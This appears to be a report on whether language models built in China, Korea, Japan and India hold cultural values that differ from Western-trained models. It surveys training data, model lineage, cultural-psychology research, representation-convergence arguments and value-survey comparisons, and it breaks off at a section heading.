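# Cultural frameworks in language models trained on Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Hindi text, and whether they can be reconciled with Western-trained systems

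## Which models are meant, and what text they are trained on

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. American companies make most of the best-known models and train them mostly on English. Developers in China, South Korea, Japan and India have built their own models, partly to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Many also hope that training on more local text will improve a model's knowledge of local life and make its answers fit local values.

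Researchers disagree about whether such models differ in outlook, and a difference on one topic would not settle the question, because they are looking for a framework, meaning a connected set of values, background knowledge and habits of reasoning that shows up across many answers. In this report, a Western-trained model is one that a developer in the United States or Europe trained mostly on English text. A regional model serves the speakers of one country or language, as Sarvam-M does for India. A global model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama, targets no particular region. Alibaba's Qwen is a Chinese model, but it also counts as global because it supports 119 languages.

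### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model goes through a huge body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training program slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to make the right token more probable. LG AI Research pretrained its K-EXAONE model on 11 trillion tokens, according to *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026).

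Continued pretraining takes an existing model, called the base model, and pretrains it further on new text, often in another language. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, because the base model has already learned grammar, arithmetic and many facts.

Post-training turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. LG's engineers describe three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields, and automated checks reward correct answers. In preference learning, it produces several answers to one request, and training favours those that score better against a set of criteria. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, which accounted for about 8.2 trillion of roughly 8.5 trillion tokens according to SK Telecom's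 *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). But developers decide during post-training which answers count as good, so it could affect a model's values more than its small share of the text suggests.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Kim Tae-yoon, who heads SK Telecom's foundation model office, says in Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* that the company wants to use its large A.X K1 to teach models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. The two models can easily come from different countries. DeepSeek, for instance, has released small "DeepSeek-R1" models that are Qwen or Llama models trained on the answers of its own larger system. When a study lists "DeepSeek" among its models, readers have to check whether it used the larger system or one of these small models.

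### The models and their makers

The Chinese models that come up most often are Qwen, from the e-commerce company Alibaba; DeepSeek, from a startup in Hangzhou; and ERNIE, from the search company Baidu. Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight models, which means anyone may download and modify their parameters. Chinese developers relied on American models at first, but only briefly. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, ChatGPT took many in China by surprise, and DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model little more than two years later.

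South Korea has K-EXAONE from LG, the A.X series from SK Telecom, HyperCLOVA X from the internet company Naver, and Solar from the startup Upstage. Japan's LLM-jp is an open research project that publishes its training corpus along with its models. A Tokyo university group and a national research institute build Swallow by adapting American open-weight models to Japanese.

The Indian models have the most varied origins. Sarvam AI, a startup, built Sarvam-M on a French model from Mistral and has since developed models of 30 and 105 billion parameters with government support. Krutrim comes from a company started by the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola. Airavata, a Hindi assistant from a research group at IIT Madras, is ultimately based on Llama 2. A university in Abu Dhabi and its partners built Nanda, another Hindi model, from Llama 3. BharatGen is a consortium led by IIT Bombay. 김 (2026),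 in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, reports that the Indian government had picked 20 model projects from 506 applications by August 2026, and that the startup Soket AI has published Eka-1, a model of 26.3 billion parameters.

### What "trained on Korean text" can mean

Someone who describes a model as trained on Korean text may have any of three quite different histories in mind.

A developer may train a model from scratch on a large amount of local text, as Naver did in 2021. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) reports that Korean made up less than 0.02 percent of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3, by character count, so Naver assembled a Korean corpus of 562 billion tokens, much of it from its own services. Blog posts supplied almost half. Online communities, news, reader comments and a question-and-answer site supplied most of the rest, and foreign-language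 Wikipedia supplied less than 1 percent. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes the successor's training data as about one third Korean, one third multilingual text with a large English component, and one third code.

A developer may also take a foreign model and continue its pretraining on Korean text. SK Telecom built A.X 4.0, from July 2025, by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further on large Korean datasets. Swallow and Nanda were built in a similar way for Japanese and Hindi, respectively.

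The lightest version adds only local post-training to an existing model. The clearest example is Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI made from a Mistral model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Indian-language material. Much Korean work on Qwen takes the same approach, since developers can fine-tune an open-weight model on a modest set of Korean examples. Such a model's background knowledge comes mostly from text chosen by the foreign company that pretrained it.

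Foreign models can shape a domestic model trained from scratch by generating some of its training text, even if it inherits none of their parameters. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch, with no foreign weights, as part of what it calls a national sovereign AI effort. Yet the model's English web text comes mainly from a public corpus of the American chipmaker NVIDIA, and SK Telecom generated part of the synthetic data with "stronger open-source models" alongside its own. Developers can also reuse parameters from their own earlier models. LG enlarged K-EXAONE to more than three times its size and then continued its pretraining to produce the version described in LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*. Upstage took about 2.3 percent of Solar Open 2's parameters from its predecessor, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

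### How much of Korea's output starts from Chinese models

In October 2026 Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank, published a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University. Choi traced 1,845 models to the foundation models they derive from. Korea-linked accounts had uploaded them between January and August to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that 49.3 percent derived from a Chinese model, 35.9 percent from an American one and 14.9 percent from a Korean one. Qwen alone accounted for 864 uploads, or 46.8 percent. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 percent and the American share was 79.5 percent. By 2025 the Chinese share had reached 22 percent.

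These are counts of uploads. The headline of The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) describes them as services, which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. An industry official quoted in the article links the trend to "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work". The Tribune's *Chinese AI powers half of Koreas new models* adds that no Chinese chatbot was among the ten most-used AI apps in Korea in July, and that the researchers found no reference to Chinese models in roughly 1,900 public code repositories of 36 major Korean companies. Choi answers that such figures miss models that developers download and run themselves. That seems right, though it leaves the true extent of use unknown. The study does establish that an account's nationality does not reliably indicate where a model was pretrained.

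The same issue had already disrupted the government's own project to develop domestic models that can compete worldwide. Officials had planned to keep four of the five teams that entered, but in January 2026 they kept only three, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) describes the controversy over foreign technology that surrounded the decision. Officials eliminated Naver Cloud because it had used components of Qwen, which, according to Moon, broke the programme's requirement of technological independence. The government then offered an extra place to unsuccessful teams and new applicants, but Naver said it was not considering another application.

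Naver had earlier reported the largest Korean share of pretraining text of any of these companies. The contest's rule concerned the origin of a model's components, which is reasonable if the worry is that a supplier might cut Korea off, but it did not cover how much Korean writing went into the model.

### Published language shares

When Korean developers disclose their training mixture, Korean makes up a minority of the text, and only a small share in recent large models. SK Telecom reports that Korean fell from 15.40 to 6.15 percent over the stages of A.X K2's pretraining, while English rose from 72.72 to 90.24 percent. Upstage reports that English makes up more than 80 percent of the data for Solar Open 2. *KORMo* (2025) describes an open research model trained on a little over 5 percent Korean, a level chosen for stable bilingual learning, and compares this with about 0.06 percent in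 Meta's Llama 2. LG gives a total data size and lists six languages for K-EXAONE, but its account of the pretraining data doesn't give each language's share.

Kim Tae-yoon told Computer Weekly that A.X K1, unlike models that primarily use English, "was designed from the ground up to learn in Korean". Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, partly supports his claim. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that general Korean passages take 527 tokens on average, compared with 906 using Qwen3's tokenizer. But this only measures efficiency, and the training data for the next model in the line is overwhelmingly English.

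A small share can still be a lot of text. In the first stage alone, A.X K2 was trained on 1.12 trillion distinct tokens of Korean web pages, about twice Naver's entire 2021 corpus (the comparison is rough because the two companies count tokens differently). It is not obvious whether a model's outlook depends on the share or the absolute amount, and this can't be determined from the percentages.

The kind of text changes as well. From the second stage on, SK Telecom selects text for educational value and difficulty and sorts documents into 14 academic and professional fields, and distinct Korean web text drops to 0.06 trillion tokens. Blog posts and forum threads like those that filled Naver's first corpus, where people argue about matters such as how to treat a mother-in-law, presumably score poorly on these criteria. Much of the remaining text is synthetic. *Solar Open Technical Report*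 (2026) explains that Upstage responded to the scarcity of Korean text by synthesizing 4.5 trillion tokens for Solar Open 1, which it trained on 20 trillion. For Solar Open 2, Upstage set the ratio of real to synthetic text at 4 to 6. LG describes synthetic text that carries specialized knowledge and reasoning patterns from one language to another. The content of a Korean sentence in the training data may therefore come from a source in another language.

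Japan's LLM-jp is more balanced. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025), which used version 3 of the LLM-jp corpus, reports that English makes up about 46 percent of the training mixture for most of its models. Code makes up a small part and Chinese and Korean almost none. That leaves roughly half for Japanese, a share the team reached by doubling some of the Japanese text. For the Indian models, 김 lists languages without proportions. Eka-1 concentrates on 22 languages of India and about 20 others, including Burmese and Sinhala.

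Chinese companies disclose the least about their training text. For *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, Wang, Jo and Mimno (2025) reviewed the technical reports and found mostly vague descriptions instead of figures for each language. Alibaba describes the Qwen text as multilingual with "a significant portion" in English and Chinese. DeepSeek mentions coverage beyond those two languages. The reports for InternLM, a Shanghai model, come closest, but their figure of 86.46 percent of the total combines Chinese and English web pages. Developers outside China also withhold such information. Among popular open models worldwide, the share whose developers disclose their training data fell from nearly 80 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

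### An indirect look at the Chinese mixture

If developers will not publish the mixture, one can still test which languages their models handle well. Wang and colleagues compared six Chinese and four Western open-weight models, all of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 21 language variants. Their main measure, information parity, takes the same sentence in English and in translation and compares how surprising each is to the model:

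$$\mathrm{IP} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}(\text{English})}{\mathrm{NLL}(\text{translation})}$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is high when a model assigns a text a low probability, so a higher IP means a smaller gap between how well the model predicts the translation and how well it predicts the English. The models also answered 900 reading-comprehension questions in each of 17 languages.

The Chinese and Western models were strong and weak in almost the same languages. Across languages, their average parity scores correlated at about 0.93 and their reading scores at 0.98 or higher. The clear exception was Mandarin, in which the Chinese models did better. The Chinese models were good at French and German but as weak as the Western models on China's minority languages. No model was good at recognizing Kazakh in the script that Kazakhs in China use, and most could not identify Uyghur.

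The paper interprets this as a sign that developers everywhere pursue the same benchmarks and share training resources. That is plausible, but some of the correlation would appear anyway, because the web has a great deal of French and almost no Jingpho for any developer to collect. The test passages are also translations from English, and the models are small ones from 2025 or earlier. The main limitation is that the study measures competence, and two models could read Korean equally well but give different answers about filial duty. The result makes it more likely that the models were trained on similar text, but it doesn't show whether they have similar values.

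### The yardsticks for values

To compare a model's values with people's, most studies borrow questionnaires that social scientists wrote for humans.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has repeatedly interviewed people in many countries since 1981 about family, religion, work, politics and trust. One question asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. A researcher can put the same question to a model and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

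The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map reduces ten such questions to two coordinates for each country. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. One of the ten questions is how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Plotting a model among the countries makes a striking picture, but the model's position is based on only ten questions.

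The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) comes from psychology and has 36 statements, six each on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. One of the authority statements, for example, is that obedience to parents is an important virtue.

### Language, country and culture

The World Values Survey (WVS) groups its results by country, while developers sort training text by language, and these groupings don't match. Fewer than half of Indians named Hindi as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, so a study that compares a Hindi model with the Indian average is also comparing it with speakers of Tamil, Bengali and Marathi. Much of what Indians write online is in English, and developers count it as part of their English training text.

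Chinese presents the opposite problem, because mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore share a written language but are different societies, and the WVS surveys them separately. The mainland and Singapore use simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones, and the script alone can change a model's answer. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a case in which ChatGPT describes the Uyghur people differently in the two scripts, and attributes the difference to censorship. The spoken language also varies. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026), Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company built a Cantonese model, complains that the "whole AI revolution is in English and Mandarin", while Hong Kong's schools, hospitals and police work in Cantonese.

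## Why text in different languages might produce different frameworks, or might not

Two models can differ in the facts they give, the choices they endorse, and how they sort and explain things. For example, only one may be able to state how much cash a guest should bring to a Korean wedding. One may advise a son to turn down a job abroad because his parents are getting old, while the other advises him to take it. If a user asks why an employee stole from the till, one may cite his character and the other his debts and his manager.

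Any of these differences can exist without the others, so evidence about one doesn't settle whether the other two exist. For example, a model could learn every rule of Korean etiquette from English guidebooks and still advise people to ignore them.

### How a corpus could set a model's defaults

The case for difference starts from how pretraining works. A model learns which words tend to occur near which others, and so it also picks up which claims go with which. A standard measure of association between two words or phrases is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

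$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a,b) is the probability that both phrases occur in the same passage, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "elderly parents" occurs in 1 percent of passages and "moving in" in 2 percent. By chance, both would occur in 0.02 percent of passages. If they occur together in 0.2 percent of passages in one corpus, the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. If they occur together in 0.04 percent in another, it is log 2, or about 0.7. A model trained on the first corpus should be more likely to suggest moving in when a user asks about ageing parents.

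Users leave a lot unsaid, and a model fills the gaps with defaults, the assumptions its training made probable. If its defaults on family, work, illness and the state all leaned the same way, they would amount to a framework.

That last step is the weakest. A strong association between "mother-in-law" and "duty" doesn't show whether writers accept the duty or resent it, and a large corpus contains many examples of both attitudes. Post-training can also change the defaults a model learned from its corpus. Text may miss part of what separates cultures, too. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) compares countries by how people draw common concepts and by how the corresponding words relate to one another. The drawings matched established patterns of cultural similarity better than the words did, with a median improvement of 32 percent.

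### What psychologists found in people

The idea that habits of explanation vary by culture comes mostly from psychology. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes analytic from holistic thinking. Analytic thinkers detach an object from its surroundings, assign it to a category, and explain its behavior by rules about that category. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole context and explain events by relationships within it. They also accept some contradiction and look for a middle way between opposing claims. For example, Aristotle explained a stone's fall by a property of the stone, its "gravity". Ancient Chinese thinkers looked to a field of forces and explained the tides correctly.

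According to the theory, East Asians think more holistically and Westerners more analytically, probably because their social lives differ. Social organization directs people's attention, attention shapes their beliefs about causes, and those beliefs favour some ways of reasoning over others. India doesn't fit this division neatly. Nisbett and colleagues credit it with a strong logical tradition of its own, so Hindi text wouldn't necessarily push a model in the same direction as Chinese text.

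*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) makes a related claim about self-construal, the way people understand themselves in relation to others. People with an independent self-construal see themselves as separate individuals with their own traits and aims, while people with an interdependent one see themselves as defined by relationships, attending to others and trying to fit in. The usual illustration is a pair of sayings, the American "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" and the Japanese "the nail that sticks up gets pounded down."

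*Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) is especially useful here because it separates culture from language. The researchers gave people sets of three words and asked which two were most closely related. With seagull, squirrel and tree, people could pair the seagull with the squirrel by category or the squirrel with the tree by relationship. The participants were European Americans and bilingual Chinese from the mainland, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, and the researchers tested the bilinguals in Chinese or in English.

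The Chinese participants sorted more by relationship than the Americans did, whether they were tested in Chinese or English. Mainlanders and Taiwanese did so more in Chinese than in English, while people from Hong Kong and Singapore sorted the same way in both. Ji and colleagues suggest that people who learn English early and use it daily have one set of concepts for both languages, while later learners keep two. But Hong Kong and Singapore were also under British rule for more than a century, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the age at which people learned English.

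The design can be applied to models fairly directly, with training data replacing upbringing and the language of the prompt replacing the language of the test. The theory behind it applies less well, because if social life produces holistic thinking, a model can acquire only as much of it as people put in writing.

Later research is mixed. In *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar" within the Context of the World Cultures?* (1993), the anthropologist Melford Spiro replied to Markus and Kitayama that the contrast exaggerates both sides, and that a culture's official idea of the self is not the same as how its members experience themselves. Official ideas are well represented in text, however, so a language model may learn them even where they don't match people's experience. In 2002 Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier pooled many studies and found that European Americans were no less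 collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese showed large differences from European Americans.

Some laboratory findings have not held up well either. An earlier experiment found that Japanese viewers of an underwater scene remembered more of the background than Americans did. In 2009 Evans, Rotello, Li and Rayner tracked the eyes of Chinese and American participants as they looked at photographs, and found that both groups had similar eye movements and memory for objects. This counts against a general difference in attention, though it isn't a failed replication of the underwater study, because the pictures were different and the participants were Chinese rather than Japanese.

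Using ten measures of social orientation and ten of thinking style, Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, found that differences between cultures and social classes did not necessarily reappear between individuals within a group. This challenges the idea that cultural traits come as a package, since a Korean with unusually close family ties need not be an unusually holistic thinker. A model's score on one such test is therefore poor evidence about its other habits, nor does it reliably show where the training text came from. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored as holistic on tests of thinking style despite a great deal of English training text.

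### Whether the language itself matters

Linguistic relativity, also known as the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, holds that a language itself, and not only what is written in it, affects how its speakers think. In the strong form, a language determines what its speakers can think, so they cannot conceive of a distinction the language lacks. In the weak form, a language makes some distinctions habitual and so influences what speakers notice, remember and group together. Few researchers now defend the strong form. The result for mainlanders and Taiwanese in the word-sorting experiment fits the weak form.

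Other evidence for the weak form has been hard to replicate. Mandarin has vertical expressions for time, and Boroditsky reported in 2001 that Mandarin speakers were quicker to judge that March comes before April after seeing a vertical array of objects than after seeing a horizontal one. Two groups of researchers failed to reproduce the effect in 2007.

Wording can also make values seem to differ when they don't. Ji and colleagues point out that "pride" has two Chinese translations, one usually negative and one positive, and that a translator would turn either back into "pride". One of the ten questions behind the cultural map is about national pride.

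In a recent comparison of far more languages, *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) used two multilingual models to represent the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages as vectors, or lists of numbers. For each language, they ranked all pairs of concepts by similarity, then compared the rankings across languages. Their index is one minus the rank correlation, so 0 means identical rankings and 1 means unrelated ones. It averaged 0.910 and 0.932 for the two models. The correspondence is better than chance but weak, probably in part because the models were given single words without context.

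Social and cultural words matched better across languages than words for nature and motion, at 0.874 against 0.924 in one of the two models. The social and cultural group consists of things like colours, numerals, time words and tools. It wasn't built to cover duty, shame or loyalty, so the result doesn't show that values are widely shared.

### Why models might end up alike anyway

Models from different countries may end up with similar frameworks because their developers use much of the same training data. Even several Korean mixtures are mostly English. Distillation can pass one model's habits to another, and training experiments can test whether it does. Post-training also makes models more alike if companies everywhere reward a polite and harmless assistant.

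A single multilingual model might also fail to reflect different frameworks because the morals expressed in languages with abundant text could override those in the rest. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) raised this concern. They used one model to score moral statements in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, and the scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 between languages. This agreement is weak evidence about the cultures, because the model's training had pushed translations of a sentence toward the same vector, and the test statements weren't meant to capture cultural differences.

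A company could avoid all these causes of convergence by collecting its own text and writing its own standards for a good answer. A deeper cause would be that all the text describes the same world.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large models recover the same structure behind them.

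A representation in this sense is a function f that turns an input into a vector. The similarity of two inputs to a given model is the inner product of their vectors:

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$$

Two models are aligned if they treat the same inputs as similar, even if their vectors have no numbers in common. Huh and colleagues measured this by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and calculating the fraction that matched. If k is 10 and three neighbours match, the score is 0.3. On Wikipedia images and their captions, language models that were better at predicting text were also more aligned with vision models. They explain this by arguing that few representations work for many tasks at once, that larger models are more likely to find them, and that training favours simple solutions.

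The mathematical argument uses PMI, the same quantity as the case for difference. Imagine that the world is a series of events z and that each kind of data records every event in its own one-to-one code, x for text and y for images. Events that occur together are then recorded together in both, and

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(y_a,y_b)$$

A suitable learner, whose similarities approximate PMI up to a constant, would end up with the same similarities from either source. (The derivation covers models that learn to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs, a different exercise from predicting the next word.)

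Both arguments rest on the same account of what a model learns but make different assumptions about the data. Chinese and English corpora contain different festivals, court cases and family quarrels, and their writers choose what to mention, so the corpora are not two recordings of the same events. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one recordings, and they give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something an image could hardly convey. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without removing them. If that is right, two large models could represent physics and geography in similar ways and still keep the different biases of their corpora, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect shared values.

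The evidence for convergence is also disputed. Even in the original study, agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to meaning. Longer vectors produce more similarity by chance, and searching more layers for the best match raises the maximum score. They shuffled the pairs to measure the scores expected from chance alone, then corrected for them. Most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared, though agreement about near neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for the maximum could itself have removed the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question.

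*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of items from which each model's nearest neighbours are drawn, and the image–text agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models match a photograph of a car with the few other cars available. In a large one, the vision model's match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The lower score is still hundreds of times above chance, but what the models share is broad categories. If cultural differences are mostly fine distinctions within categories like "family" or "respect", this kind of agreement would not rule them out.

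In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models that were each trained on one language, with at most 0.1 percent English in the non-English corpora. They gave the models translations of the same sentences and measured how similarly the models represented them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences. Similarity was 0.82 between English and German and 0.65 between Chinese and Hindi. After a single rotation of one model's vectors, they could find the right translation 88.7 percent of the time.

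They then tested whether the match affects a model's output. While a German model was completing a sentence about one country's capital, they replaced its internal state at the country's name with the rotated state of an English model reading about another country. In 85 percent of cases, the German model's output shifted toward the other country's capital. Among Japanese, Chinese and two other languages, the lowest figure was 66 percent.

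This is good evidence that corpora with no shared text can lead to compatible internal structures. But the evidence covers facts such as capitals, and a model can represent "children should obey their parents" without being inclined to agree with it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) likewise reports models that have similar representations but reason differently. The similarity is also incomplete when one model learns many languages. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes such models as keeping language-specific information alongside the shared structure, with the greatest similarity in the middle layers.

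### Could two frameworks be wholly untranslatable?

If the frameworks of a Chinese and an American model couldn't be translated into each other, they couldn't be reconciled. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of the idea of two such frameworks.

Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable, which is what a different conceptual scheme would have to be. People who speak of different schemes usually identify a scheme with a language, so a different scheme means a language we cannot translate. They add that each scheme fits the world or experience in its own way, and sentences that fit all the evidence are simply true. But Davidson held that we understand truth in another language through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white",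 which already contain a translation. Without a translation, we have no idea what it would mean for the sentences to be true, and no good reason to think that the noises are a language at all.

Davidson also considered partial failure of translation. To interpret anybody, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our own standards. When a remark still puzzles us, we can say that the speaker has a different concept or a different belief, and no evidence forces the choice. Davidson thought that if talk of many schemes makes no sense, neither does talk of a single one, so he didn't conclude that everybody shares one scheme.

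Probably the best reply came from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued in 1983 that learning a language is different from translating it. Children learn their first language with nothing to translate it into. An adult can learn a second one the same way, then see that a word in it has no equivalent in the first and explain why. Davidson had teased Whorf for using English to describe Hopi ideas that supposedly could not be put into English. On Kuhn's view, a long explanation of that kind teaches the reader some Hopi, which is why it can succeed where translation fails. His argument supports the claim that some parts of a language can't be translated, but it does much less to support the claim that none can, because a bilingual person understands both languages.

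Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, try to identify which concepts resist translation. One of their examples is the Mandarin *xīnkǔ le*, a phrase that acknowledges someone's hard work and, depending on the situation, also marks rank or a debt of gratitude. They represent a concept as a cloud of vectors, one for each use in context. A good translation must map the centre of one cloud close to the centre of the other and preserve which uses lie near each other. "Good job" may meet the first requirement but not the second, because it loses the social distinctions. If no map meets both within a chosen tolerance, they call the pair "unalignable".

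Under this definition, whether a pair is alignable depends on the tolerance and on the model that produces the vectors, so a pair might become alignable with a better model. Hsieh and Lian concede that they cannot tell from their evidence whether more data would fix the failures, and they do not claim that translation fails in general. Large models trained in several languages resemble Kuhn's bilingual more than Davidson's alien. Words for respect, obligation or gratitude could realistically match only in part across languages, and even with a perfect translation, two models' moral judgments could still differ.

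These positions lead to different expectations:

| Hypothesis | Value surveys | Prompt language | Training experiments | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus associations set defaults | Models answer like the people who wrote most of their text | Answers move toward the society behind the text in that language | More local text moves answers further | The same idea has different neighbours in different models |
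| The language itself has an influence (weak relativity) | Survey language matters apart from a model's origin | The same model shifts even when the content is identical | Translated text alone produces some of the shift | Language-specific features affect answers |
| Shared sources and aims | Models resemble each other more than they resemble local people | Small shifts | Separate data and different post-training drive models apart | Similarity falls when models share no data |
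| A shared world (Platonic hypothesis) | No firm prediction about values | Facts stay the same | Models with separate corpora still align | Similarity grows with scale, even without shared data |
| Wholly separate schemes (strong relativity) | Questions have no equivalents to compare | Answers in two languages are not comparable | Facts do not transfer between languages | No mapping does better than chance |

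## What value surveys show about models built in China and the United States

The first researchers to give human value surveys to language models tested almost entirely American models and got similar results. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's models, five in the paper's final version, the ten questions behind the cultural map. They told each model that it was "an average human being" and plotted its answers on the map with those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations, but they varied more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values.

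Atari, Xue and colleagues found much the same in *Which Humans?* (2023). According to the summary in Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the models' answers to psychological measures were unusual by world standards and most resembled those of "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations.

Tao and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American developers. Chinese models help to separate these possible causes. If the developer's country or the share of local text in the training data matters much, a Chinese model should answer more like Chinese people than an American model does.

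### Ten Chinese and ten American models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese models with ten American ones. The Chinese group included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, ERNIE 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and the American group included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4. All the models took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) and answered 19 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). The WVS questions ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers chose these questions because they share one wording and one scale. Some other parts of the survey, such as those on political regimes, lack answers from Chinese respondents.

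Each model answered in English and in Chinese, and in each language it was told it was Chinese, told it was American, or given no nationality. The researchers ran every combination 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared the results with MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and WVS answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans.

They wanted to compare priorities, so they had to remove differences in how generously people and models use a scale. They first converted each respondent's ratings to distances from that respondent's own average, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

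$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same pattern of high and low ratings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite pattern. Suppose that person A rates four items 5, 4, 2 and 1, person B rates them 2, 3, 5 and 4, and a model rates them 5, 5, 3 and 3. Their averages are 3, 3.5 and 4. Subtracting these gives (2, 1, −1, −2) for A, (−1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5) for B and (1, 1, −1, −1) for the model. The model's cosine is about 0.95 with A and −0.89 with B. Without the subtraction, the cosines would be 0.97 and 0.86, and the model would seem to resemble both people. (Haslett and colleagues also divided by each respondent's standard deviation, which doesn't change the cosine.)

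On the World Values Survey questions, the models' cosine similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. The gap was roughly 0.285 for models from Chinese developers and 0.315 for models from American ones. This 0.03 difference is statistically significant and in the expected direction, but it is only a tenth the size of the average gap. English prompts can't explain the models' lean toward American answers, because the researchers compared Chinese respondents with the answers the models gave in Chinese.

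On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.175, and there was no evidence that a model's origin affected it. This result is harder to interpret because the average answers of the Chinese participants were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so even a model that gave exactly those answers would show a small gap. One possible reason is that the Chinese participants disagreed more with one another, in which case no single set of answers could resemble most of them. Haslett and colleagues found that the gap was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average, so the models lean American on this questionnaire too. The WVS result is still clearer, because there the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals.

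The paper's finding that all 20 models answered more like Americans strictly holds only for the MFQ-2. Five models, including GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, refused some WVS questions, for instance on abortion, in all 20 runs and were left out of the main WVS analysis. Some of them answered when assigned a nationality, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 are missing from both WVS analyses.

### The items behind the American lean

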